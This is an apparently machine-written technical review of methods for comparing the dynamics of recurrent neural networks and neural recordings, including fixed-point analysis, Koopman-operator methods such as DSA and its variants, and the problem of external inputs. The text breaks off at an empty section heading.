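# Comparing the Dynamics of Recurrent Neural Networks and Neural Recordings, and the Problem of External Inputs

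## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and when two count as the same

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network with feedback connections, so the activity of its units at one moment helps determine their activity at the next. Brain circuits also have feedback, and neuroscientists often use trained RNNs as models of them. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience want to know whether two such systems (two trained networks, or a network and a recorded piece of cortex) work in the same way. One family of methods compares their dynamics, the rules by which activity changes over time. Most of these methods treat each system as if it received no external input, although nearly every system of interest does. The newest methods try to separate the effects of that input from the system's own dynamics.

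### States, trajectories and fixed points

The activity values of all units at one moment make up the *state* of the network, $x(t)$. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural architectures, define the state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what happens next without any need for the full history. *Input*, $u(t)$, is any signal that reaches the system from outside. With these two quantities one rule covers every RNN:

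$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).$$

A feedforward network keeps nothing from one evaluation to the next, so it has no such rule. Many current architectures do, including gated recurrent networks (LSTMs and GRUs) and the structured state-space models now used to process long sequences. For the brain, *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) takes $x$ to be the firing rates of simultaneously recorded neurons, leaving out unrecorded ones, and writes the rule in continuous time as $dx/dt = F(x, u)$. Running this rule in short steps of length $\Delta$ gives the discrete form $x(t+\Delta) \approx x(t) + \Delta F(x,u)$.

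The state of a network of $N$ units is a set of $N$ numbers, which is a point in an $N$-dimensional *state space*. Over time, the point traces a *trajectory*. Vyas and colleagues use the example of a pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity, so its state space is a plane. An arrow at each point of the plane can show where the pendulum would go next, and together the arrows form the *flow field*.

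Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, give an example small enough to solve by hand:

$$\dot x_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1/2 - x_2.$$

Both rates of change vanish at exactly three points, $(0,0)$, $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(-1,-\tfrac12)$. These are the *fixed points*: a state placed there stays there. To see what happens nearby, one replaces the curved rule by the straight one that fits it best at that point. This is *linearization*, and the matrix of partial derivatives that does the job is the Jacobian. At the origin it is

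$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about $0.37$ and $-1.37$. An eigenvalue is the rate at which a small displacement along one particular direction grows or shrinks. Here one direction grows and the other shrinks, which makes the origin a *saddle*. At the other two points both eigenvalues equal $-1$, every small displacement dies away, and the point is an *attractor*. A state that starts near the saddle slides off to one attractor or the other, so even this tiny system can hold one bit of memory.

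In discrete time, the rates of growth and decay become multipliers. With steps of $0.1$, a displacement from the saddle is multiplied at each step by about $1.04$ in the direction where it grows and $0.86$ in the direction where it shrinks. The boundary between growth and decay is a multiplier of size 1 instead of a rate of 0. Complex eigenvalues mean that the displacement rotates as it grows or shrinks.

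Nobody can solve a thousand coupled equations by hand, and simulation finds only some of the fixed points. Running a network forward leads to its attractors, and running it backward leads to points that repel in every direction. Neither leads to saddles. Sussillo and Barak's way round this was to define a scalar that measures how fast the state moves,

$$q(x) = \tfrac12 |F(x)|^2,$$

and to minimize it numerically from many starting states, taken from trajectories of the network at work. The scalar is zero at fixed points of every kind and nowhere else.

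Sussillo and Barak tried the search on a 1,000-unit network trained as a "3-bit flip-flop". Three input channels carry occasional pulses of $+1$ or $-1$, and each of three outputs has to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The rest were saddles with a single unstable direction, and these did the switching between memories. When Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the size of an input pulse from 0 to 1, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle and then crossed into the neighbouring memory. Training had produced this arrangement without anyone designing it.

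The search also finds *slow points*, where $q$ is small but not zero. A network trained to report the average of its last two input pulses had a two-dimensional sheet of them, which served as memory for two numbers over the half-minute or so that a trial lasted. Vyas and colleagues stress, however, that a linearization holds only near its own point. Between the fixed points of a strongly nonlinear system, the actual flow can be quite different from any of the linearizations.

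### What geometric measures compare

Fixed points describe one network at a time. Comparing two networks by their outputs is easy, but matching outputs are weak evidence that the networks work the same way, since different mechanisms can produce the same output. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) separates functional measures, which compare outputs, from representational measures, which compare internal activity, and treats each as incomplete.

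The usual representational measures are geometric. A researcher presents the same $m$ stimuli to both networks and stores the responses in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron. Each row refers to the same stimulus in both matrices, but the columns don't correspond, because neuron 7 of one network has no natural counterpart in the other. The measures differ mainly in how they handle this. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) reviews the common ones. Linear regression predicts one matrix from the other, and its score depends on which network is used as the predictor. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of neurons in each network that correlate as strongly as possible across the two. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching neurons. *A Toolbox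 for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how RSA reduces each system to a table of distances between its responses to every pair of stimuli, then judges a model of a brain region by how well its table matches the measured one.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into wide use, is close in spirit to RSA. For matrices whose columns have mean zero its linear version is

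$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Procrustes analysis rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as near as possible to the other, and reports the gap that remains: $\min_Q \|X - YQ\|_F$ over all orthogonal matrices $Q$.

None of these measures depends on the order of the rows, so when the rows are successive moments, the measures can't detect which state leads to which. Suppose we shuffle the rows in the same way for both networks. Then $X$ becomes $PX$ and $Y$ becomes $PY$ for some permutation matrix $P$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity, $Y^\top X$ doesn't change, and neither does the CKA score. The same is true of the other measures.

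Take two networks of two units each, and four states at the corners of a square: $a = (1,0)$, $b = (0,1)$, $c = (-1,0)$, $d = (0,-1)$. The first network follows the rule

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

a quarter turn, and runs round the square: $a, b, c, d, a$. The second follows

$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which exchanges the two activities, so that it alternates between $a$ and $b$, or between $c$ and $d$, depending on where it starts. Suppose that four stimuli put each network into the four corners, and that a researcher records the responses and lines them up by stimulus. The two matrices are identical. Every geometric measure reports a perfect match between a network that cycles through four states and one that flips between two.

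Aligning the rows by time would reveal this difference. It would also distinguish the sequence $a, b, c, d$ from the sequence $a, c, b, d$, which are the same four-step loop with two states swapped.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, call them false positives and false negatives. To demonstrate false negatives, they trained many networks on the flip-flop task. All the networks stored their eight memories at the corners of a (distorted) cube, but Procrustes analysis grouped them by architecture, much as CKA and a variant of CCA had done in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). To demonstrate false positives, they took three model circuits for perceptual decisions, one with two attractors, one with a line of attractors and one with a single attractor, and chose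 inputs that made their average trajectories coincide. This error arises partly from comparing only averages. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* shows that a shape measure that also compares the fluctuations around the average can recover some of the lost information, so the criticism applies to the common geometric measures and not to every possible one.

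### Conjugacy, and how much a comparison should ignore

The theory of dynamical systems has its own notion of sameness. Let one system follow $f$ and another follow $g$. They are *conjugate* if there is a continuous, invertible map $\varphi$ (with a continuous inverse) from the states of the first to the states of the second such that

$$g \circ \varphi = \varphi \circ f.$$

This condition means that you reach the same state whether you advance the first system one step and then translate the result, or translate first and then advance the second system one step. Such a map carries every trajectory of one system onto a trajectory of the other. It preserves the number and type of fixed points, as Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) note in *InputDSA*, but not distances or angles. It also preserves the number of steps in a loop, so no such $\varphi$ exists between the two square-walking networks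 above.

The definition leaves a great deal of freedom to $\varphi$, and methods of comparison differ in how much of that freedom they keep.

If *any continuous invertible map* is allowed, the notion of sameness is very coarse. Exchanging $b$ and $c$ in the four-step loop counts as harmless relabelling, though no rotation or other linear map of the plane performs it. A one-unit network that halves its activity at every step, $x \mapsto x/2$, is also conjugate to one that keeps only a third, $x \mapsto x/3$, because the map $\varphi(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,|x|^{p}$ with $p = \log 3/\log 2$ turns the first into the second. Conjugacy therefore preserves the fact that activity decays to zero but not how quickly it decays, which may be what an experimenter cares about.

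If $\varphi$ has to be an *invertible linear map*, $\varphi(x) = Cx$, then two linear systems are the same when $A_2 = C A_1 C^{-1}$. Eigenvalues survive this, and with them the speeds of decay and the frequencies of rotation, so that $x/2$ and $x/3$ now differ. The shape of the motion does not survive. Stretch the first axis of the quarter-turn network by a factor of two and its rule becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

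It still takes four steps to come round, but the first unit now swings twice as far as the second.

If we allow only *rotations and reflections* (orthogonal matrices, for which $C^{-1} = C^\top$), the original and stretched matrices count as different. The squared entries add up to 2 in the original matrix and 4.25 in the stretched one. No rotation or reflection changes this sum, so none can align the two matrices.

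None of these choices is neutral, as the debate over static representations illustrates. CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation, whereas linear CKA ignores only rotations, reflections and overall scale. Kornblith and colleagues grant, in favour of the wider invariance, that the next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear transformation of its input, so the transformation does not appear to change how the network operates. But they prove that a measure with this invariance gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as data points, however different they are. They add that networks trained from different starting weights agree in which directions of activity are large, and the wider invariance ignores this regularity. Williams and colleagues show that when the allowed maps form a group and preserve lengths, as rotations and reflections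 do, the best-alignment distance is a true metric, which clustering methods rely on. This means that the distance is symmetric, and that two systems that both lie close to a third must lie fairly close to each other.

Searching for a general $\varphi$ is also computationally infeasible in all but the simplest systems, because $\varphi$ can be arbitrarily complicated. Ostrow and colleagues' method, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), therefore fits a linear rule to each system and then aligns the two rules by rotations and reflections.

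### Autonomous and driven systems

The square-walking networks have no input. They are *autonomous*: the present state alone decides the next one, $x(t+1) = f(x(t))$. A *driven* system follows the full rule, with $u(t)$ in it. A pendulum left to swing is autonomous, and while a finger pushes it, its trajectory departs from the arrows of its own flow field. In a linear model the two influences sit side by side,

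$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t),$$

where $A$ holds the *intrinsic dynamics*, the way the state would change without input, and $B$ is the *input operator*, the way an input changes the state.

Intrinsic dynamics and the effects of input are harder to separate in nonlinear systems. Linearizing around a state $x^*$ and an input $u^*$ gives an $A$ and a $B$ that both depend on $x^*$ and $u^*$, so a steady input can alter the intrinsic dynamics. Vyas and colleagues call this a contextual input. For example, Sussillo and Barak analysed a 200-unit network that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input to select the frequency. Each input value had its own fixed point at the centre of the oscillation, and the eigenvalues there predicted the frequency well. Those fixed points do not exist without the input. The inputs to their flip-flop network are brief pulses, so Sussillo and Barak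 could leave the input out of the search for fixed points. They listed inputs that keep varying while the network computes as a possible extension.

Huang and colleagues accept autonomy as a fair approximation for working-memory circuits and for central pattern generators, the circuits behind rhythmic movements such as walking. They consider most other systems driven, and many run in a *closed loop*, where what the system does affects the input it receives next. It can be hard to tell from recordings alone whether a system is autonomous or driven. Motor cortex shows rotating activity during arm movements, which looks like intrinsic dynamics, but Vyas and colleagues cite an experiment in which the cortex needed continuous input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to generate its patterns during skilled movement. A comparison that ignores inputs may attribute to one system dynamics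 that arise in its surroundings.

Researchers use such comparisons for different purposes. Those who train networks want to know what mechanism training has produced, because the training procedure specifies only the function to perform. For instance, *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) fits an $A$ and a $B$ to recurrent networks that learn by trial and reward, and compares differences in their wiring with differences in their dynamics. Neuroscientists want to test models. A living circuit is expensive to record and hard to run under new conditions, so they train an RNN on the recordings, or on the animal's task, and study its equations instead. This is useful only if the RNN has the same dynamics as the circuit. Ostrow and colleagues mention two more practical questions: whether two individual brains perform a computation in the same way, and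 how to align recordings from different days so that a brain-machine interface, which turns neural activity into commands for a device, keeps working.

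## Comparing dynamics through fitted linear operators

Linearizing a network around a fixed point describes its dynamics only near that point, but DSA needs a single linear rule for the whole motion. Such a rule can exist even for a strongly nonlinear network if it acts on other quantities in addition to the activities.

### Linear rules for nonlinear systems

Consider a network of two units that follows

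$$x_1(t+1) = 0.9\,x_1(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = 0.5\,x_2(t) + x_1(t)^2.$$

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. But we can treat $z = x_1^2$ as a third quantity. Since $x_1$ keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, $z$ keeps 0.81, and

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ z \end{pmatrix}(t+1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ z \end{pmatrix}(t).$$

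This rule is linear, and it is exact for every state, however far from the fixed point at the origin.

Bernard Koopman introduced the general version of this trick in 1931. Any numerical function $v$ of the state is an *observable*. The *Koopman operator* $K_f$ turns it into another observable, the value that $v$ will have one step later:

$$(K_f v)(x) = v(f(x)).$$

The operator is linear even when $f$ is not, because the future value of a sum of two observables is the sum of their future values. But there are infinitely many observables, and for most systems no small set of them is self-contained in the way that $x_1$, $x_2$ and $z$ are, so researchers approximate the operator with a finite matrix.

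Each eigenvalue of the Koopman operator is the factor by which a particular observable is multiplied at every step. In the example, the eigenvalues include 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81, which is the square of 0.9. Multiplying two such observables gives another, whose eigenvalue is the product of theirs, so even a tiny nonlinear system has infinitely many eigenvalues. Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* that no finite number of eigenvalues can represent the motion of a chaotic system.

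The operator helps with comparison because it turns a search for a curved map into a search for a linear one. Suppose that $\varphi$ is a conjugacy from a system $f$ to a system $g$. Every observable $v$ of the second system then gives an observable $v \circ \varphi$ of the first. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, write this translation as a linear operator $C_\varphi$ and show that

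$$C_\varphi K_g = K_f C_\varphi,$$

so a conjugacy between two systems always produces a linear match between their Koopman operators.

### From a recording to a distance

*Dynamic mode decomposition* (DMD) estimates a finite Koopman matrix by regression. The columns of a matrix $Z$ hold the measurements at successive times, and the columns of $Z'$ hold the measurements one step later. The least-squares matrix for predicting $Z'$ from $Z$ is $A = Z'Z^{+}$, where $Z^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $Z$. How much of the dynamics $A$ captures depends on the observables in the columns, and raw activities alone often give a crude fit.

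Ostrow and colleagues take the extra observables from the past. To see why this works, imagine recording only the first unit of the quarter-turn network from the previous section. Its activity runs $1, 0, -1, 0, 1$. After a 0 the next value may be $-1$ or $1$, so the present value alone predicts nothing. With the previous value added there is a rule, $x(t+1) = -x(t-1)$, and regression on the pairs $(x(t), x(t-1))$ returns

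$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the matrix of the full two-unit network. This is *delay embedding*. A theorem by Floris Takens says that, under mild conditions, enough delayed copies of a partial measurement reconstruct an autonomous system up to a smooth invertible map.

With these parts in hand, DSA takes four steps:

1. Stack each measurement with several earlier ones into one long vector, and collect the vectors from all trials.
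2. Find the $r$ directions in which these vectors vary most, discard the rest, and rescale each direction to the same variance (*whitening*).
3. Regress the next whitened vector on the present one. The result is an $r \times r$ matrix $A$.
4. Do the same for the other system, with the same $r$, and compute

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C \in O(r)} \| C A_1 C^\top - A_2 \|_F,$$

where $O(r)$ is the set of orthogonal matrices. $C$ appears on both sides of $A_1$ because a rule has an input and an output, and a change of coordinates rotates both. An angular version measures the angle between the two aligned matrices instead and runs from 0 to $\pi$. Only $r$ has to agree between the systems, so the numbers of neurons may differ. Ostrow and colleagues prove that $d$ is a true metric. They add that anyone who cares only about conjugacy can give up that property and search over all invertible matrices.

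Redman and colleagues drop the alignment and compare eigenvalues only. They rely on a theorem by Igor Mezić, which they state as follows: two systems that each settle to a stable fixed point are conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues agree. (This has to mean conjugacy by a smooth map with a smooth inverse. The merely continuous map from $x/2$ to $x/3$ in the previous section joins systems with different eigenvalues.) Estimated eigenvalues never agree exactly, so Redman and colleagues measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance. It comes from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one pile of material into the shape of another. For two systems with $r$ eigenvalues each, $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$, the squared-cost version amounts to the cheapest pairing,

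$$W = \min_{\pi} \Big( \sum_i |\lambda_i - \mu_{\pi(i)}|^2 \Big)^{1/2},$$

up to a constant factor. In special cases $W$ and $d$ coincide. If both matrices are symmetric, for instance, each has perpendicular eigenvectors, a rotation can line up the two sets, and only the mismatch between eigenvalues remains.

### A case where the two distances disagree

Take

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

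Both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so $W = 0$. For the orthogonal distance, split $A_2$ into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A_1$ stays symmetric under any rotation, so the antisymmetric part always contributes 0.5 to the squared distance. The symmetric part has eigenvalues of about 1.24 and 0.16, and contributes $(1.24 - 0.9)^2 + (0.5 - 0.16)^2 \approx 0.23$ under the best rotation. The distance is $\sqrt{0.73} \approx 0.85$.

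If any invertible linear map may relate the systems, 0 is the right answer, because $A_2 = C A_1 C^{-1}$ for

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If two systems count as equivalent only when a rotation or reflection maps one to the other, the distance of 0.85 is right. When both systems start at $(0,1)$, the first shrinks at once, while the second grows to about 1.5 times its initial size over three steps before it decays. This difference matters for studying how a circuit amplifies a brief signal. Under the coarsest notion of equivalence, which allows any continuous invertible map, both distances are too strict, because they would separate these two systems from one with eigenvalues 0.3 and 0.2, to which each is conjugate in that sense.

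Equal eigenvalues guarantee that two linear systems are conjugate by a linear map only when both matrices have a full set of eigenvectors. Redman and colleagues omit this condition when they write that linear systems are conjugate exactly when their eigenvalues agree. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 0.9 twice on the diagonal and a 1 in the upper-right corner has the same eigenvalues as the matrix with a 0 in that corner, but the two are not conjugate.

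In practice, DSA compares matrices fitted to whitened data, and whitening changes the distance. If the second recording equals $C$ times the first at every moment, the whitened coordinates of the two differ only by an orthogonal matrix, and the DSA distance (with no directions discarded) is 0 instead of 0.85. If the systems instead run separately, each driven by independent noise of equal strength in its two units, whitening shrinks the 1 in the corner of $A_2$ to about 0.33 and the distance to about 0.25. The distance therefore depends on what set the activity in motion as well as on the rule.

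### Tests on networks with known dynamics

Ostrow and colleagues first applied DSA to the flip-flop networks that Procrustes analysis had grouped by architecture. The 240 networks had 50 units each and covered four architectures and two activation functions. The DSA distances between them were all close to zero, and a linear classifier using these distances did little better than chance at telling the architectures apart. A measure that found everything similar would also pass this test, so it is equally important to test whether DSA can distinguish systems with different dynamics.

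For that they took the three decision circuits whose inputs they had tuned to make the average trajectories coincide. They simulated 200 noisy trials per network with random parameters, and a linear classifier identified the type of circuit almost perfectly from DSA distances. (The text gives 100 networks of each type, but the 5,000 comparisons it reports would fit about 100 networks in all.)

Two further tests used a ring attractor, a network whose stable states form a closed ring, like the brain circuit that tracks head direction. Ostrow and colleagues first passed the activity through increasingly steep sigmoid functions, which bent the ring without breaking it. The angular DSA distance from the original shape stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, while the Procrustes distance grew. They then removed neurons at one place, which turned the ring into a line, and varied the size of the gap. The DSA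 distance from the line with the largest gap stayed near 0 as the gap shrank, then jumped almost to $\pi/2$ when the ring was nearly complete. Conjugacy predicts this jump, because no continuous invertible map turns a line into a ring.

The method can also be applied to training, with each epoch treated as a time step. Ostrow and colleagues used 21 summary statistics of image-recognition networks during training to identify which of four learning rules had produced them. A linear classifier using the DSA distances was correct in 88.5 percent of cases, compared with about 55 percent for an earlier classifier by Nayebi and colleagues, who had published the data. Accuracy averaged 81 percent over a wide range of DSA settings.

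Redman and colleagues also tested the eigenvalue distance on training dynamics. Mathematicians had already shown that two optimization algorithms, online mirror descent and online gradient descent, are conjugate. A third algorithm, bisection, is conjugate to neither. Redman and colleagues swapped eigenvalues at random between algorithms and recomputed the distance. For the conjugate pair, 25 percent of the shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one, so the test found no difference, while no shuffle did so for the pairs that included bisection. The results on neural networks are less clear. Redman and colleagues conclude that networks with 5 and with 40 hidden units have non-conjugate training dynamics because their eigenvalues don't overlap. But the same shuffle test found no difference between these networks, since 55 percent of the shuffled distances were at least as large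 as the real one.

All the recurrent networks in Ostrow and colleagues' tests received input, but the regression never included it. They define a system by $\dot{x} = f(x,t)$, with no separate term for input. They treat different stimuli only as "conditions" and fit the trials from all conditions together. In the flip-flop test, every network received the same 64 input sequences, which removes one source of difference between the networks but may also make them look alike. The ring received a constant drive in the bending test. In the cutting test, the drive had a fixed strength but changed sign at random, so that activity wouldn't get stuck at an end of the line.

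The results for the decision circuits are harder to interpret because the circuits' inputs differed by design. Ostrow and colleagues attribute DSA's success there to noise inside the networks, which reveals how a circuit responds to small disturbances. They may be right, but without an input term in the fit, we can't tell how much of the separation came from the recurrent dynamics and how much from the inputs. Their claim that DSA applies to any dynamical system goes further than these tests support.

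### Delays, rank and the cost of the search

The settings varied a good deal from one test to the next:

| Test by Ostrow and colleagues | Delays | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop networks | 75 | 100 |
| Decision circuits | 100 | 50 |
| Bent ring | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ring cut into a line | 10 | 100 |
| Learning rules, image-recognition networks | 4 | 45 |

With too few delays, the present vector doesn't determine the next one. The fit loses part of the dynamics if the rank is too low and fits noise if it is too high. Ostrow and colleagues recommend trying a grid of values and keeping those that predict the data best within a tolerable computing time.

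Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, automate the choice of rank. Their method, fastDSA, keeps only the directions whose singular values exceed a known multiple of the median singular value. This threshold comes from random matrix theory, which describes how large the singular values of pure noise tend to be. They tested it on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, spread over 128 simulated channels, and recovered the correct rank of 3 under moderate noise. When the threshold gives different ranks for two systems, they use the larger, because in their simulations too low a rank raised the prediction error sharply and too high a rank raised it only slightly. The threshold tends to keep too many directions when the data are very clean, because the median singular value then no longer reflects noise.

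The number and spacing of delays have no such solution. Behrad and colleagues compared several selection methods on Lorenz data. A full grid search gave the smallest reconstruction error, about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ of the signal for 1,000 samples, but it was slow and often chose the largest number of delays allowed. Two faster standard methods left errors of 18 to 35 percent. They conclude that no available procedure is both reliable and scalable.

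The search for $C$ takes most of the computing time. The problem is non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest one, which makes the reported distance too large. A single comparison took Ostrow and colleagues between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a GPU. At 30 seconds each, comparing all 28,680 pairs among 240 flip-flop networks would take about ten days.

The original optimizer makes $C$ orthogonal again after every update. Behrad and colleagues offer three replacements. The penalty method lets $C$ drift, minimizing

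$$\|A_1 - C A_2 C^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda \|C^\top C - I\|_F^2,$$

and moves to the nearest orthogonal matrix only at the end. The Riemannian method travels along the curved surface that the orthogonal matrices form. The landing algorithm takes straight steps in directions tangent to that surface and adds a small pull back towards it.

On the ring-attractor tests, all three algorithms gave much the same answers as the original and ran about 15 times faster. (For the bending test, the paper's discussion section says 150 times, but its results section says 15.) To measure accuracy, Behrad and colleagues generated pairs of matrices with up to 256 rows, each pair related by a known orthogonal matrix, so the true distance was zero. The landing algorithm found this zero more often than the original optimizer, while the other two found it less often as the matrices grew. Behrad and colleagues recommend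 landing as the default. However, every test matrix was symmetric, and for symmetric matrices sorting the eigenvalues gives the exact distance without a search. Matrices fitted to neural activity are rarely symmetric, so the accuracy of the search on realistic matrices is less certain.

Another way to save time is to skip the alignment. kwDSA, which Kamiya, Kitazono and Oizumi proposed in 2024, fits the operator with kernel functions and compares eigenvalues by the Wasserstein distance. When Behrad and colleagues repeated the ring-to-line test with added noise, kwDSA responded more weakly to the change than fastDSA did, and it got worse as the noise increased. FastDSA detected the change even when the noise exceeded the signal.

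They also built two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues and different eigenvectors. FastDSA separated them and kwDSA struggled, which Behrad and colleagues put down to fastDSA's use of eigenvectors. The example doesn't support that explanation. At their fixed points the two systems have the Jacobians

$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} -\alpha & 0 \\ 0 & -\beta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_B = \begin{pmatrix} -\mu & \kappa \\ \kappa & -\mu \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},$$

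where the value of $\kappa$ makes the eigenvalues agree. Both matrices are symmetric, and a rotation by 45 degrees turns one into the other, so the orthogonal distance between them is zero. DSA is sensitive to the angles between eigenvectors, not to where they point, and here both pairs are perpendicular. The separation must come from the nonlinear terms or from the fitting. Moreover, both systems settle to a stable fixed point with the same eigenvalues there. By the theorem that Redman and colleagues cite they are conjugate, and under that notion of sameness kwDSA was right not to separate them.

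### Whether an orthogonal alignment is the right one

Godara and colleagues object to the alignment itself, however well the search performs. They show that an orthogonal match between Koopman operators is neither sufficient nor necessary for conjugacy.

Two systems whose Koopman operators match under an orthogonal map need not be conjugate, because an orthogonal map between observables need not come from any map between states. One that comes from a map between states preserves products, so mapping $v$ and $w$ and then multiplying gives the same result as mapping $vw$. Most rotations lack this property. For example, suppose one system consists of all sequences of two symbols that extend endlessly in both directions, and each step shifts the sequence one place. A second system does the same with three symbols. A unitary map, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation, matches their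 Koopman operators exactly. But the first system has $2^n$ states that recur after $n$ steps and the second has $3^n$, so they can't be conjugate. Both systems are chaotic, so the example is only weak evidence about networks that settle to fixed points.

An orthogonal match is also not necessary. The translation $C_\varphi$ is orthogonal only if $\varphi$ preserves the measure on the state space, which in the simplest case is volume. Even the scaling $\varphi(x) = 2x$ does not preserve volume. Whitening fixes this for linear maps but not, in general, for nonlinear ones.

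Godara and colleagues' alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), starts from a family of candidate maps $\varphi_\theta$. For each candidate it computes, by regression, the matrix $P_\theta$ that translates the observables, and it reports the smallest remaining mismatch,

$$\min_\theta \frac{\|P_\theta F - G P_\theta\|_F}{\|P_\theta\|_F},$$

where $F$ and $G$ are the fitted Koopman matrices. Unlike DSA, CSA is not a metric.

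Godara and colleagues first compared CSA and DSA on the logistic map $x \mapsto kx(1-x)$ at ten values of $k$, describing the same dynamics once with sines and cosines and once with polynomials. The pairwise distances should not depend on this choice. Distances across the two descriptions correlated with those within a description at 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. The second test used delay embedding, as DSA normally does. They took a map that shrinks the distance to the point $\tfrac12$ by a factor $r$ at each step, and relabelled its states with a wavy but invertible function. As the waves grew stronger, the CSA distance between the original map and the relabelled version never exceeded about 0.08, while the DSA distance, scaled for the rank, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8.

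The comparison favours CSA by construction. Godara and colleagues acknowledge that they gave CSA a family of maps that contained the true one. In the second test, CSA also evaluates the true rule at chosen states, which is impossible with neural recordings. Their version of DSA omits the whitening step.

In the second test, too, the restriction to orthogonal matrices is only part of the problem. A trajectory of the original map is a constant plus a multiple of $r^t$, so its fitted matrix needs only the eigenvalues 1 and $r$. The wavy relabelling adds higher powers of $r$, which gives the two fitted matrices different eigenvalues. No invertible matrix can then align them, and a comparison of eigenvalues would also show a difference. The Koopman operators of the two systems do match, but each recording supplies a different small set of observables, and the fit covers only those. Two conjugate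 systems can therefore be a positive distance apart because of what the experimenter measured.

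## Comparing fixed points, vector fields and noisy trajectories directly

Several groups compare other features of the dynamics instead of fitting a linear operator, which depends on the chosen observables. With a network's equations, they can compute fixed points or evaluate the *vector field* (the rule that gives the arrows of the flow field) at any state, but a recording provides only trajectories, which are usually noisy.

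### Graphs of fixed points

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, geometric measures grouped networks by architecture, but the same networks looked much more alike when the researchers compared their fixed points and the routes between them. They trained 2,880 networks per task, covering four architectures (a plain RNN and three gated ones), two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization, with 30 random starts for each combination. The tasks were the 3-bit flip-flop, a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input, and context-dependent integration, in which a network adds up one of two noisy input streams and ignores the other.

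For the flip-flop, they turned each network into a graph with the fixed points as nodes. To get the edges, they started the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and counted where it went. Sussillo and Barak's two-variable system, with a saddle between two attractors, would give the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

because each attractor keeps the states near it and the saddle sends half of them each way. Bending or stretching the state space hardly affects these numbers. The rows need a comparable order, so the researchers sorted the fixed points by the network's output at each one. The distance between two networks is then the Euclidean distance between their matrices.

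On a two-dimensional map of these distances, the flip-flop networks no longer separated by architecture or activation function. The distance is defined only between matrices of the same size, so the researchers dropped every network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. This removed less than 10 percent of the networks, but those are the ones whose topology is most likely to differ, so part of the agreement comes from the selection.

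Results on the other tasks were more mixed. The sine-wave networks didn't group either, but each had a single fixed point per input value, so their topology had little room to vary. The integration networks, whose fixed points approximate a line, did cluster by activation function on the map. However, the edges for this task joined nearest neighbours instead of recording transitions, and nearness depends on geometry, so these clusters may not reflect topology at all. Linearization also showed that the plain networks held their running total along one direction with a multiplier of 1, whereas the gated networks spread it over many directions with multipliers near 1.

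### Aligning two vector fields

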